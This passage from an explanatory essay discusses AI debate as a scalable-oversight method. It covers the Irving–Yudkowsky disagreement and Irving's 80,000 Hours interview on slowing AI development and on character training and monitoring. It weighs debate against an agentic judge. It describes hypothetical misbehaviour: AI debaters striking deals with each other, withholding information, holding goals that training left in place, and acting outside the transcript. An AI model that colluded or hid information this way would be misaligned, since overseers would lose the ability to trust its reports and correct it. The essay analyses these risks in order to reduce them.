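This disagreement affects how much the safety case is worth. If Irving is right, a method that covers only low-stakes work could help people solve the harder problem, but if Yudkowsky is right, it could produce years of useful research and still leave institutions unable to handle what comes next. Yudkowsky's argument about AI systems striking deals with each other also suggests that rivalry would stop working at about the capability level where people need it most.

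Despite this disagreement, Irving said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast about global problems, that the right time to slow AI development is "now". He thought that one company would struggle to do this alone, but that agreement among fewer than ten people might be enough. When Reed, the interviewer, asked how the leading companies plan to deal with misaligned superintelligence, Irving described a mix of character training, some form of scalable oversight and a lot of monitoring. Debate, a form of scalable oversight, would be only one part of that plan. Character training affects the goals debaters bring to the game, and monitoring could catch actions that don't appear in the transcript.

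### A safety gain or a transfer of risk

Critics can fairly say that debate moves the dangerous part of oversight somewhere less visible. Irving and colleagues place no restriction on how the debaters work and hope that they will be about as capable as AI systems trained with no safety measures. Making the judge simpler does not make these debaters safer. The criticism is right if the debaters have live access to outside systems, share goals that training hasn't removed, or work on decisions where one mistake is intolerable.

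Supporters can answer that somebody has to search anyway. A judge with a browser would have much the same powers as Bob, and no opponent would examine its verdict. Alice and the judge both examine Bob's claims, and he can't approve his own work. Debate is therefore an improvement on an agentic judge if Bob exposes omissions more often than he discredits complete reviews, and if his searches can't do much harm. Developers can measure how often he does each by planting omissions in some reviews, and can limit the harm by giving him read-only copies of registries. They have no comparable way to confirm that a pair of debaters isn't withholding something, so for now the improvement is easiest to defend where a mistake can be reversed. A hospital could keep its decision reversible by trying the drug on a few closely monitored patients before changing its policy for everyone.
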